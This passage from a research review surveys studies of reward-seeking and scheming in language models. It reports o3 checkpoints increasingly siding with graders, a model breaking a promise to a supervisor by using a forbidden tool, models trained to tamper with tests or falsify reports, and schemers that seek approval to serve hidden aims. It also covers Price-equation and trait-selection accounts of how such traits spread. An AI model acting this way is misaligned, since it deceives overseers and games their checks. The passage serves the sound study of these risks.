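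They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced its abilities. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When two of these other parties disagreed with each other, its choices changed much less over training.

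In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using the tool. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the other wanted honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
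|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A developer who tested only with a grader known to reward honesty would have concluded that the later model was more honest. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

They also examined models that had learned to tamper with tests when another group trained them on coding tasks. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

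This measures goals in the motive sense, unlike Everitt and colleagues' score, because it concerns what the model uses its abilities for when two parties want different things. The experiment is also evidence that models can take account of their training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

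But the measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from a schemer, which seeks approval to protect another aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that a schemer would have no reason to satisfy graders that could no longer affect what it cares about. Their method might be able to test this with documents that describe a grader whose scores no longer affect training. A model that still followed the grader would probably value its approval. A model that stopped might be a schemer, but it might also have concluded that the scores no longer counted as reward.

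The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo may be less of a reward-seeker than o3. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

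### Why a trait spreads in training

Højmark and colleagues measured a motive at different stages of training. Other researchers have tried to explain why training makes any trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, where answers become more common in proportion to their reward, it is

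change in trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Cov, the covariance, is positive when answers with the trait tend to get more reward. Suppose 40% of a model's answers mention the grader and average 0.6 in reward, while the others average 0.5. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.024. The share of answers that mention the grader therefore rises by 0.024/0.54, or about 4 percentage points, to 44%.

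A trait can spread without causing the higher reward. In a small simulation, the researchers rewarded actions for their quality and gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that appears in none of the model's outputs has no covariance with reward, so training cannot spread it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy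 model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before reward-seeking prevails.

A simplified example shows how variety can have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task with either a habit specific to it or a general habit of working out what the grader wants. The general habit starts out 1,000 times rarer than each specific one. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles every habit that works on its task. With one kind of task, both habits double 20 times, so the general one remains 1,000 times rarer. With ten kinds of task and two rounds for each, every specific habit doubles only twice. The general habit doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any specific one.

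The framework does not measure a goal in any of the three senses, since the trait could be a motive, a way of planning or a tendency to write short sentences. It does help explain how a model could acquire an aim that holds across contexts. But the aim need not be bad, because working out what users want also succeeds in many environments. If graders always rewarded what users wanted, training would favour this habit and reward-seeking equally. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes, as in Yudkowsky's example of human ratings that contain systematic errors.

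Training has even less basis for selecting between a model that values reward and a schemer that seeks reward to serve a later aim. If they give the same answers, they get the same rewards, and training favours neither. A schemer might do slightly worse if it spends effort on later plans instead of the task, or better if a long-term aim makes it more persistent. The size of these effects depends on the model and its training, and cannot be derived from any theorem about planning or coherence.
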